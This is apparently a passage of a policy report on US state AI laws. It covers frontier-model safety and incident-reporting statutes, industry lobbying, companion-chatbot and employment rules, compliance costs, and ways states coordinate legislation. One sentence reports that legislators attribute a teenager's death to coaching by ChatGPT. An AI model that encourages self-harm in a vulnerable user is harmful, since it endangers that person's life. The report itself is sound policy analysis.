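If the incident also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. One call to the right authority might satisfy all three, but the developer would be wise to assume it still owed the ordinary reports.

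The deadlines also depend on what the engineers know on Monday. If they have good reason to believe then that the incident qualifies but don't confirm it until Friday, the Illinois report is due on Thursday, because the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. New York's act lists both that starting point and the moment when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and a company might argue that it can use the later one. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. The company could argue that this was Friday, which would move the deadline to March 20.

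A developer might not have to report to New York if its model were unreleased and ran only on computers in California, because the RAISE Act doesn't cover models with no connection to New York. Illinois's reporting section has no such limit in its text. Whether Illinois could enforce it against work done entirely in California is a constitutional question.

### OpenAI wants matching laws

OpenAI supports these laws as part of a strategy it calls reverse federalism. It wants several large states to enact matching laws that companies then treat as a national standard, which would normally come from Congress. It hopes Congress will eventually adopt something similar. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, writes that states can create a national standard "by passing laws that mirror one another".

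Lehane names three core elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He acknowledges that legislators often add provisions to win votes, but warns that too many additions would cause "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. He also warns against "mission creep", in which states make national security decisions or conduct technical reviews that he thinks federal experts should handle.

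His case against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for large companies than for small ones. He writes that conflicting laws would divert resources from safety, especially at startups, but these three laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of their requirements. Large developers do have to file with several agencies, and their lawyers have to check each additional definition.

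The strategy also serves OpenAI's interests. Politico reported that the laws OpenAI favours would give it a stable legal framework with little regulatory force and little new liability. Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's successful lobbying for nearly identical privacy laws in many states. Several of those states later made their privacy laws stricter, which suggests that uniformity between state AI laws may not last either.

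OpenAI has already changed what it considers the common standard. California's and New York's laws don't require audits, but OpenAI listed audits among the core elements after Illinois adopted them. Calvin told Politico that the company's earlier state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", while its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

### Anthropic treats the laws as a starting point

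Anthropic has been more open to states adding to the common text. Its own 2025 proposal for legislators was fairly modest, and CSIS found that it was the only one of nine frameworks without security measures to protect models from theft or tampering. Later that year the company endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. Anthropic said in its endorsement that it would prefer federal rules but didn't think the country should wait for them. It also asked for later improvements, including more detail from developers about their safety tests and a way for regulators to update the rules. Super PACs with ties to the company then spent heavily to support Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's stricter bill.

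Anthropic's support has not moved steadily from weaker bills to stronger ones. In August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. That bill would have required more than any frontier AI law a state has since enacted.

Both companies can support these laws at fairly low cost because they published safety frameworks before any state required it. They differ mainly over what should happen next. OpenAI wants other states to copy the core of the existing laws and stop there, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a law to build on. Anthropic's position makes stronger protection easier to achieve but the rules less predictable. A company with a reputation for caution may gain commercially from stricter rules, just as OpenAI gains from stable ones.

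### Massachusetts, Michigan and Republican-led states

Massachusetts and Michigan have considered similar bills, but neither has enacted one. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, describes both bills as being at earlier stages. Massachusetts's S. 2630, like the California and New York laws, would require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would make audits mandatory, but CSIS judged that the bill was not close to approval and might lose that requirement, as SB 53 did. AEI's October comparison still covered only the three enacted laws.

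No Republican-led state has enacted a law of this kind. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill in early 2026 that would have required AI companies to have safety and child-protection plans. Republicans control Utah's legislature and governorship, but the White House opposed the bill and it failed.

Lehane suggested to Politico that laws in Republican-led states may emphasize children's safety more. If so, OpenAI will find it harder to keep the wording of state laws consistent, because those laws would have to regulate chatbots as well as catastrophic risk. Because the three existing laws all come from states with Democratic governors and legislatures, they are good evidence that the text can spread among such states but not that it could become national.

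### A common standard or a rising one?

Lawyers disagree about whether Illinois made state law more uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law reinforces a common regulatory model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) finds that it adds to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine is more accurate about the central duties. The three states' laws cover the same models, define catastrophic risk in the same way and require frameworks on the same ten subjects. None of them forbids what another requires, so a large developer can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point.

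But the strictest rule has changed as states have added requirements. New York added a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that can write new rules. Illinois kept New York's deadline and fines, made registration yearly and added audits. California's AB 1 would go beyond both, with an even shorter deadline, state-assigned evaluators and emergency orders. Much of that would be mission creep under the definition Lehane gave in July.

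I therefore expect the shared definitions to last longer than the shared level of strictness. Two additions to California's law are not many to generalise from, and New York's experience shows that copying can also weaken a strict bill. No state has yet restored the release ban that New York gave up. Illinois's audit requirement is the only major new duty that a state has added in copying California's law so far, and it passed with OpenAI's support.

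AB 1 would be a harder test of the states' alignment, because it would change the California text that New York and Illinois copied. It would lower the computation threshold and count research spending instead of revenue, so even the definitions would no longer match. If New York and Illinois didn't make the same changes, a developer with high research spending and little revenue would have the full set of duties in California and only the lighter ones in the other two states.

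## How fragmented are state AI laws, and what does that cost?

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, cited a similar number when he complained that states were going "in fifty different directions", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). But only 28 of those bills became laws that require anything of private companies building or using AI.

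### Bills, laws and duties

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI laws enacted that year. Sixty-seven deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or share them. Another 27 impose no duties and instead, for example, set up a study group or allow tests of self-driving vehicles. A further 22 bind only public bodies, such as police forces that use AI to write reports. The remaining 28, about 2% of the bills introduced, place duties on private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems in their work).

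The bill total is also inflated. MultiState's earlier analysis, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), explains that "AI-related" covers budget items and facial recognition. The count also includes both bills in each New York pair, although a pair often produces one law.

That analysis lists the 26 laws with private-sector duties that states had enacted by November 2025. Only 13 states passed such laws, and California passed eight of them. MultiState classifies ten of the 26 as developer laws, some of which require very little. An Oregon law, for example, bars anything other than a human from using certain nursing titles. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, brought the number of developer laws to at least eleven.

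Other trackers get very different totals because they count different things. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, cites the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which counts only private-sector bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) is narrower still, covering bills likely to affect how companies develop or deploy AI. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives a count from New York University. The table's only 2026 bill total comes from RiskTemplate's *State AI Laws Tracker 2026* (2026), a vendor's page that cites MultiState and is a weak source.

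| Tracker | 2025 bills | 2025 laws | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 1,561 bills by March |
| New York University | Not given | 159 | 109 laws by July 1 |
| NCSL, private sector only | 589 | Not given | Not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum, narrow count | 210 | 20 | Not given |

States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but they did not enact more laws. They had enacted 121 AI laws by the same date in 2025, according to Brennen, and the number of states with at least one new AI law fell from 39 to 29. Brennen doesn't separately count the laws that bind private companies, but mentions 14 on companion chatbots, at least six on health insurers' use of AI, and Colorado's revised AI act. That makes at least 21 by July; Illinois's frontier law and California's September bills came later. Few of these 21 laws apply specifically to AI developers. The chatbot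 laws, for instance, apply to whichever company offers the chatbot to the public.

Counting laws is a poor way to measure their burden, because one demanding law can cost a company more than fifty deepfake laws. Engine, which advocates for start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026) that the volume of chatbot bills matters less than their requirements, which have become more aggressive.

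### Can a company obey them all?

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user, are a good test of how much state rules differ. Twelve states had such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

All twelve laws require the operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. An operator can build one protocol and use it in every state, but its lawyers still have to read twelve statutes. Several of these add subjects such as eating disorders or violence towards others. Frontier developers face similar duplication when one incident requires reports to three states.

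Other duties differ, but a company can meet them all by following the strictest. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that most of these states require a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, some for all users and others only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. An operator that reminds minors hourly and adults every three hours satisfies all these intervals, but some adults will get reminders that their state doesn't require.

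Even finding the strictest rule takes work. MultiState lists Georgia among the states with reminders every three hours for all users, while *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists an hourly reminder for minors there, so an operator would have to check the statute.

A company would be in much more trouble if complying with one state's law meant breaking another's. No such conflict has turned up among the chatbot, employment and frontier laws. Jones (2026), writing on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warns of "increasingly fragmented requirements" in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, but doesn't name two that conflict.

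California's newest chatbot law requires operators, in some cases, to keep a child's conversations about self-harm for at least three years. If another state ordered operators to delete all children's conversations after one year, an operator could obey both laws by applying each one to the children in that state. It would be unable to obey both only if the conflicting rules governed something it can't vary by state, such as how it trains a single model for the whole country.

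### Age checks, audits and lawsuits

California and New York passed the first two companion-chatbot laws in 2025. California then went much further with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025. The legislators who wrote the bill attribute his death to coaching by ChatGPT.

| | Lighter rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
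| Age checks | In most states, the extra duties apply if the operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor | Colorado and, for some features, Georgia require reasonable methods of estimating age; California requires operators to determine age or treat every user as a child |
| Audits | None of the other eleven states requires one | California requires independent child-safety audits |
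| Enforcement | New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | California, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue |

Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* is the source for the New York penalty. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) cites Oregon and Washington as examples of a trend toward allowing private lawsuits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), New Hampshire also lets people sue when a chatbot knowingly encourages a child to do certain harmful things, though most counts of companion-chatbot laws leave the state out.

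*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) relies on age information that a phone's operating system or an app store passes to the chatbot. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. By default, a child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Under these defaults, a child in California would never see a reminder that appears every three hours.

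Two provisions of the law reduce the cost of complying with several states' rules. An operator may reuse a risk assessment it prepared for another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. An operator that keeps children out avoids most of the duties, but it must still determine users' ages and publicly describe how it does so.

Most states require reasonable measures to prevent harmful conversations with minors, but Connecticut bans a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of such conversations. This could be a much harder standard to meet, because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still foresee that its model might fail.

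The laws also define chatbots differently. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, find the laws "more alike than they are different" but say the most consequential difference is scope. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover services open to the public that primarily simulate human conversation, even if they weren't designed as companions. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore fall under Idaho's law but not under a narrower law in another state.

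These differences affect users as well as companies. Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill in 2026, so no state law gives teenagers there the protections that teenagers in Colorado and Idaho will have in 2027.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried a much broader approach in May 2024, when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, despite his doubts. The act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of traits such as race or sex. Deployers would also have had to set up risk-management programmes and write impact assessments.

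The act was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025 its original sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, proposed changes that would have cut deployers' duties significantly, but legislators couldn't agree on them. They postponed the act to June 30, 2026 instead.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law follows a bipartisan legislative committee's recommendations, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it.

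Colorado's new act covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and no longer requires impact assessments, according to Goodwin. The remaining duties are mainly notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). Ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

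Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that Colorado's 2024 act "was pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead" of his time. MultiState counted about a dozen broad state bills on AI deployers introduced in 2025, and none of those modelled on Colorado's act became law. Virginia came closest, but its governor vetoed the bill.

Supporters and opponents of state regulation can both cite this history. Colorado fixed its law before any company had to comply with it, and no other state had made the same mistake. But companies spent two years preparing for duties that kept changing, and some of that work was probably wasted. Because the act never took effect, nobody found out whether impact assessments reduce discrimination.

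### Rules for employers

Employers face another set of rules. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within a year of its use, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). An Illinois law on AI in employment took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a human must corroborate the result and the employee must get a notice. Tobey and colleagues wrote that no other state had such a ban. Business groups objected that the bill's broad or undefined terms would make compliance hard, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*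 (2026).

An employer can comply with all of these laws, but it has to decide how much each decision depended on software. A score that was one factor among five might "materially influence" a decision under Colorado's law without being its primary basis under California's. The simplest policy is to have a manager review every decision that used software and tell the worker, but this may go beyond what either state requires, and it costs more. This kind of fragmentation mainly affects employers that operate nationally, because an employer with staff in only one state can ignore the other states' rules.

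### What compliance costs

Most people who call the patchwork of state AI laws expensive have not estimated its cost. CCIA, whose members include large technology firms, says in its December 2026 announcement that inconsistent laws "can increase compliance costs" but gives no figure. In a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri and colleagues describe companies as unsure which rules apply to them. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell legislators how large the cost is. Funding from companies that want uniform rules is a reason to ask for estimates, though it doesn't make these claims false.

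Multiplying one state's costs by fifty is a poor way to estimate the cost of fragmentation, because it counts shared work repeatedly and doesn't subtract what a company would spend under a single national law.

A hypothetical example shows how much the method matters. Suppose a company operates in all twelve states with chatbot laws. Meeting the first state's rules, including the crisis protocol and age checks, costs $200,000 a year. Each further state costs $30,000 for lawyers, testing and small changes.

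| Hypothetical yearly cost | Start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 million | $5 billion |
| First state | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Eleven more states | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Total | $530,000 | $530,000 |
| Total as a share of revenue | 10.6% | 0.01% |

Multiplying the first state's cost by twelve would give $2.4 million, more than four times the true total. A single national law like the first state's would save each company $330,000, which is 6.6% of the start-up's revenue but a negligible share of the large developer's. The large developer would probably spend more in practice because it has more products, but even twenty times the cost would be only 0.2% of its revenue.

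The start-up is also more likely to get the law wrong. In July 2026, two months after Colorado had replaced its 2024 act, the free website AI Law Tracker still listed that act as taking effect in January 2027. A large company's lawyers would notice an error like this that a founder with no lawyer might miss.

Private lawsuits could cost far more than any of this. California's 2025 chatbot law exposes operators to claims of $1,000 per violation, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. If a court found one violation for each of 5,000 users, the start-up would owe $5 million, equal to its annual revenue.

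Frontier laws reverse the pattern because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Suppose complying with the California, New York and Illinois laws costs a total of $2.4 million a year. The large developer pays 0.05% of its revenue, and a company just above the threshold pays about 0.5%. The start-up pays nothing unless it trains a frontier model, in which case it has only the lighter duties. The argument that a patchwork of state laws overburdens start-ups is therefore reasonable for chatbot laws but weak for frontier laws.

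Legislators could add revenue thresholds to chatbot laws too, but a small company's chatbot can harm a child as badly as a large company's. SB 1119's definition of an operator includes no minimum company size. A start-up that can't afford to comply may have to bar children from its chatbot, and some of the law's supporters might accept that outcome.

### Have states learned from each other?

In 1932, Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. For AI, the argument is that nobody yet knows which rules work, so it is better to make mistakes in one state than in fifty. States can also act when Congress doesn't. Twelve states passed companion-chatbot laws while Congress was still considering its own bills.

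States have borrowed ideas from one another's AI laws. According to Brennen, most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025. IAPP's *US state AI legislation* (2025) reports that Texas followed Utah in creating a regulatory "sandbox", a programme in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules.

Connecticut may have adopted an idea that California rejected. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) says the bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Connecticut's 2026 law uses a very similar test, though the same advocates could have suggested it in both states.

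California isn't always the first state to legislate on AI. WilmerHale counts it as the third with a law on independent verification organisations for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia, although Newsom called the state's certification system the first in the nation.

States have also revised their laws quickly. California replaced its 2025 chatbot rules for minors within a year, and Colorado replaced its AI act after two years. Utah gave its 2024 AI law an expiry date, now July 2027, so legislators have to reconsider it.

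This is evidence that states copy and revise AI rules, but not that the rules have improved. Nobody has shown that a state changed an AI law because data showed the old version had failed to protect people. Colorado retreated after industry criticism, federal pressure and a lawsuit, which may have been good reasons to change the law but weren't the results of an experiment.

Federal pressure may also explain some of the agreement between states. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Brennen suggests that this may have helped steer legislators towards chatbots, although they would probably have taken up the subject anyway. States that pass similar laws because of a federal exception are not necessarily learning from each other.

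Brandeis's argument also depends on an experiment's effects staying inside the state. That is roughly true of Colorado's rules on hiring, but much less true of California's rules on frontier models, because a developer may have to follow them for a model it sells everywhere. A mistake in such a law would affect people in other states, who can't vote out the legislators who passed it.

Better evidence may come soon, because nine of the twelve chatbot laws take effect in 2027 and researchers could then compare their differing rules, such as reminders every hour and reminders every three hours. Researchers would need data on how minors use chatbots and what happens to them, which most of these laws don't require operators to publish. California's attorney general must start publishing an annual report on its child-safety audits in 2028.

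## How can states come to adopt the same text?

States that want matching laws have to get the same text through separate legislatures, each of which can change it. The methods for doing this differ mainly in who writes the text, which may be a commission of lawyers, an interest group, a network of legislators, an association of regulators, or the first state to legislate. An interstate compact, a binding agreement between states, can keep the text the same afterwards, but someone still has to draft it.

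### Uniform acts

A uniform act is a statute that a joint body of the states drafts for every legislature to enact in the same words. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has written them since 1892. According to a history from the Wisconsin Legislature, the ULC's founders feared that inconsistent state laws would lead Congress to impose uniform federal ones, and wanted the states to act first. Supporters of state AI laws have much the same worry today.

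The Commission has more than 300 members, all of them lawyers, judges or law professors whom the states appoint and the Commission doesn't pay. A proposal goes through five stages:

1. A study committee considers whether the states need a common law on the subject and might enact one. This takes at least a year.
2. A drafting committee writes the text over one or two years, with the help of a "reporter", usually a law professor. Its meetings are open to the public, and interest groups can send observers, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees*.
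3. The whole Commission debates the draft section by section at two or more annual meetings.
4. The states' delegations vote, with one vote each. At least 20 must approve, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026).
5. Commissioners take the act home and try to persuade their own legislatures to pass it.

An act generally takes at least four years to complete the first four stages, according to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015). If the Commission began studying frontier AI in January 2027, legislatures could probably consider a finished act in their 2031 sessions. California, by contrast, signed SB 53 and then introduced a bill to overhaul it within 15 months.

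The Commission's approval doesn't bind any legislature. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) describes the progress of several acts in Pennsylvania. Lisa Jacobs, a partner at the law firm, is the Commission's president. A police union and some prosecutors opposed an act on recording police interrogations, and it was unlikely to pass soon. Another act, on debt judgments, would probably need changes to satisfy a legal aid group. If Pennsylvania makes those changes, its version will differ from the uniform text.

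### Why one code succeeded and another failed

The Commission's best-known success is the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods, bank payments, secured loans and other business transactions. The Commission maintains it jointly with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They published the first official text in 1952, and Pennsylvania enacted it the next year, but New York wanted extensive changes and most states waited. By 1968 every state except Louisiana had adopted the code, and Louisiana later adopted most of it.

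Scott Meyer, a uniform law commissioner from Wyoming, told legislators that states adopted the code so widely because businesses want certainty, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. A bank and a borrower may disagree about what a rule should be, but both gain from having the same rule in Ohio and Nevada.

The Commission tried to do the same for software with the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). It began in the 1990s as Article 2B, a new article of the UCC on software licences and access to online information. The draft was controversial by 1999, and LawNext (2003) uses it as an example of how contentious the Commission's work can be. Consumer groups, libraries, many state attorneys general and some large software buyers thought it favoured software publishers. They objected particularly to terms that customers could see only after paying and provisions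 that let a publisher disable software remotely in some circumstances.

The American Law Institute withdrew from the project in 1999, so Article 2B could not become part of the UCC. The Commission approved it as a separate act that summer. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, both in 2000. Iowa, North Carolina and a few other states passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that relied on it. The Commission stopped promoting the act in 2003.

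UCITA failed more because the people it affected disagreed about who should benefit than because of speed, and open meetings didn't resolve that disagreement. A uniform act on frontier AI could face the same difficulty, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety groups all say they want consistent rules but disagree about how strict the rules should be. It might do better if limited to duties they already accept, such as publishing a safety framework, although three states have enacted those without the Commission.

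Even a successful code is hard to keep up to date. The Commission and the Institute approved a major revision of the UCC's sales article in 2003, then withdrew it in 2011 after no state had enacted it in full. In April 2026 Alaska's legislature was still considering UCC amendments from 2018 and 2022, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee hears SB 252 to update Alaska’s UCC* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a hearing. Until a state enacts an amendment, its law differs from that of the states that have.

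### What the Commission has done on AI

The Commission has not produced an AI act. In September 2023 it announced a committee to study state governments' use of AI, including procurement, audits, bias and appeals, according to CDIA, a trade association for the credit-reporting industry. None of this concerned private companies' development of frontier models.

In April 2024 the committee's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* summarised the bills then before legislatures. The bills already differed a good deal. A California bill would have set minimum standards for companies that sell AI services to the state, while a New York bill would have banned the state from buying AI until a law specifically authorised it.

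Two years later the project was still at the study stage, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees*, which also lists studies of children's online safety, neural data, and the protection of people's names and likenesses. The Commission's drafting committee on pornographic deepfakes is inactive. In February 2026 the Commission set up two new drafting committees, on deed fraud and pet custody after divorce. None of the four acts it approved that July was about AI.

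Anita Ramasastry, a former president of the Commission, acknowledged the general problem in an annual report, writing that the Commission was trying to produce laws that are "relevant, timely, and enactable in this very rapidly changing world". The Commission can move faster when it amends an existing text, and in 2026 it fast-tracked a project on cheque and wire fraud, but there is no uniform AI act to amend.

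### Model bills

Anyone, including an advocacy group, a company or a trade association, can draft a model bill and offer it to sympathetic legislators in several states. Only one legislator in each state needs to introduce it.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include conservative legislators and companies, has a model bill on AI. It would create a state AI office to look for rules that obstruct the technology and for harms that existing law doesn't prevent, according to the R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*. The state would also inventory its agencies' uses of AI and the existing regulations that affect AI. States that enacted this bill would share a procedure but not necessarily any rules for AI companies, because each office could recommend something different.

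Model bills can spread quickly and widely. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published "Copy, Paste, Legislate", an investigation that found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law. The encyclopedia article *Model law* notes that the investigation raised concerns about the influence of ALEC and other corporate-sponsored groups.

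One concern about bills drafted by outside groups is that voters may not know who wrote them, since the legislator who introduces a bill doesn't usually have to name its drafter. A part-time legislator with few staff may also not notice what a technical definition leaves out. But an outside draft can be better than what those staff could write in a few weeks. Both industry and advocates for strict AI rules draft bills for legislators, and the safety groups that sponsored SB 53 were open about their role.

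### The multistate working group

Legislators can also coordinate among themselves. In May 2023 Connecticut Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, told Pluribus News that he planned to convene colleagues from other states to discuss AI. The working group's first cohort had more than 60 members, and by October 2024 the group had over 200, from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, organised the meetings. Some were open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and staff, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024).

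The group had the most influence on legislation about AI systems that make important decisions about people. Maroney led its steering committee, whose members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. Rodriguez's Colorado AI Act drew heavily on Maroney's Connecticut bill. Maldonado's Virginia bill was based on Colorado's act and on a model bill from the group, according to the National Law Review.

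In a December 2024 open letter published by IAPP, more than 60 legislators from 32 states promised draft model bills by early January. They wrote that a model bill from some members did not mean the others endorsed it. The drafts also got some outside scrutiny, including testimony to the group that month from Bethany Abbate on behalf of a software trade association (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025).

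This coordination produced similar bills but hardly any similar laws. Each bill still needed a legislative majority and the governor's support in its own state. Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's bill in 2024, but the House didn't vote on it after the governor threatened a veto. Virginia's governor vetoed Maldonado's bill, and Colorado replaced its act before it took effect.

Opponents of state AI laws objected to how the Forum worked. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in a 2025 letter that the Forum had refused to name any members beyond its steering committee. He also asked whether federal grants awarded under President Biden had influenced its work with the states, and disputed its claim to be neutral.

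The Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, had already answered some of these criticisms that February. He wrote that the grants did not fund the group, that over 90% of the Forum's money came from the private sector, and that lawmakers set the agenda. Cruz listed Texas's AI bill among those developed with the Forum's help, but Polonetsky had denied any role in it and noted that its Republican sponsor had worked with a conservative think tank.

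Polonetsky's answer on the grants is specific, and Cruz gave no evidence against it in his letter. Cruz had a better case on secrecy, because the public could not tell which legislators had helped write the models. The Forum's neutrality is also open to question, because it gets most of its money from companies and could favour rules that suit them. In a report on state AI bills, it said it had engaged directly with policymakers on numerous proposals.

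The Forum withdrew from the group in February 2025 to protect its reputation, but legislators kept meeting. After the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that summer, members from Texas, Maryland and Vermont planned to discuss next steps, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

Princeton University started a separate State AI Policy Forum in September 2025. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* describes it as an attempt to give legislators a fresh start. Participants attend by invitation and may not attribute what they hear to anyone. Kshirsagar's *The State AI Policy Forum* (2025) says the forum exists to build knowledge rather than advocate, so it is less likely to produce a common text.

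### A private chat about frontier AI

A much smaller group has coordinated frontier AI bills. In 2025 Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, founded a private Signal chat called "Frontier AI Legislators." By March 2026 it had nine members from seven states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Its members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who later introduced the bill to strengthen it. Members share and adapt bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026).

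The chat affected at least one provision. Bores told Axios that he and his co-sponsor removed a weakened section on outside audits from the RAISE Act after other members warned that lobbyists would treat it as a ceiling for audit laws elsewhere. They saved the idea for another bill. The chat could also explain why Illinois's audit clause resembles the one in New York's first draft, though nobody has shown that the clause reached Illinois that way.

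This is strong evidence that a shared network, not just imitation of California, helped shape the frontier laws. It doesn't show that the network wrote all of them, since OpenAI's lobbying also shaped New York's final text.

The chat is open to the same complaint about secrecy as the larger group. Its members can reply that companies also coordinate privately across state capitals and that every bill still needs public votes. Vermont's Monique Priestley told Axios that one or two legislators in a state often face some of the world's largest companies alone. The chat also has no Republican members, and Republican-led states may be less likely to support a text that only Democrats have discussed.

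### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

Regulators can sometimes align their rules without going through a legislature. Insurance is the best example, because each state regulates its own insurers and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has long written common texts for the states. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A committee of regulators from 15 states had drafted it over about a year and published three versions for comment, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*.

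Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for managing AI. The programme should cover every use from marketing to claims, make senior managers responsible, include tests for errors and bias, and set stricter controls where consumers could suffer more harm. Regulators may ask for the programme's documents when they examine an insurer.

National Law Review's *State Regulators Address Insurer's Use of AI* (2024) explains that the bulletin reminds insurers to obey existing laws, such as those on unfair trade practices, when AI makes or supports a decision. Because the bulletin is not a new law, a commissioner can issue it without a vote of the legislature.

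Alaska adopted the bulletin within two months, and 20 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by the end of 2024, according to a list from the NAIC (2026). Three more states followed by March 2025, but only Hawaii did so in the next 14 months, which brought the total to 24 states and the District by May 1, 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own insurance rules or guidance instead. None of the four most populous states, which are also the largest insurance markets, has adopted the bulletin.

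The states that adopted the NAIC model bulletin made few changes to it. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) found little or no material difference in the versions issued by March 2025. Connecticut is the clearest exception. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) requires insurers based in the state to certify every year that they comply. The law firm Day Pitney called this a notable departure from the model.

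These texts may soon diverge further. In December 2026, Connecticut proposed that insurers test their AI continuously and be able to stop its unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). California's insurance department had asked insurers for information about their AI in November and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

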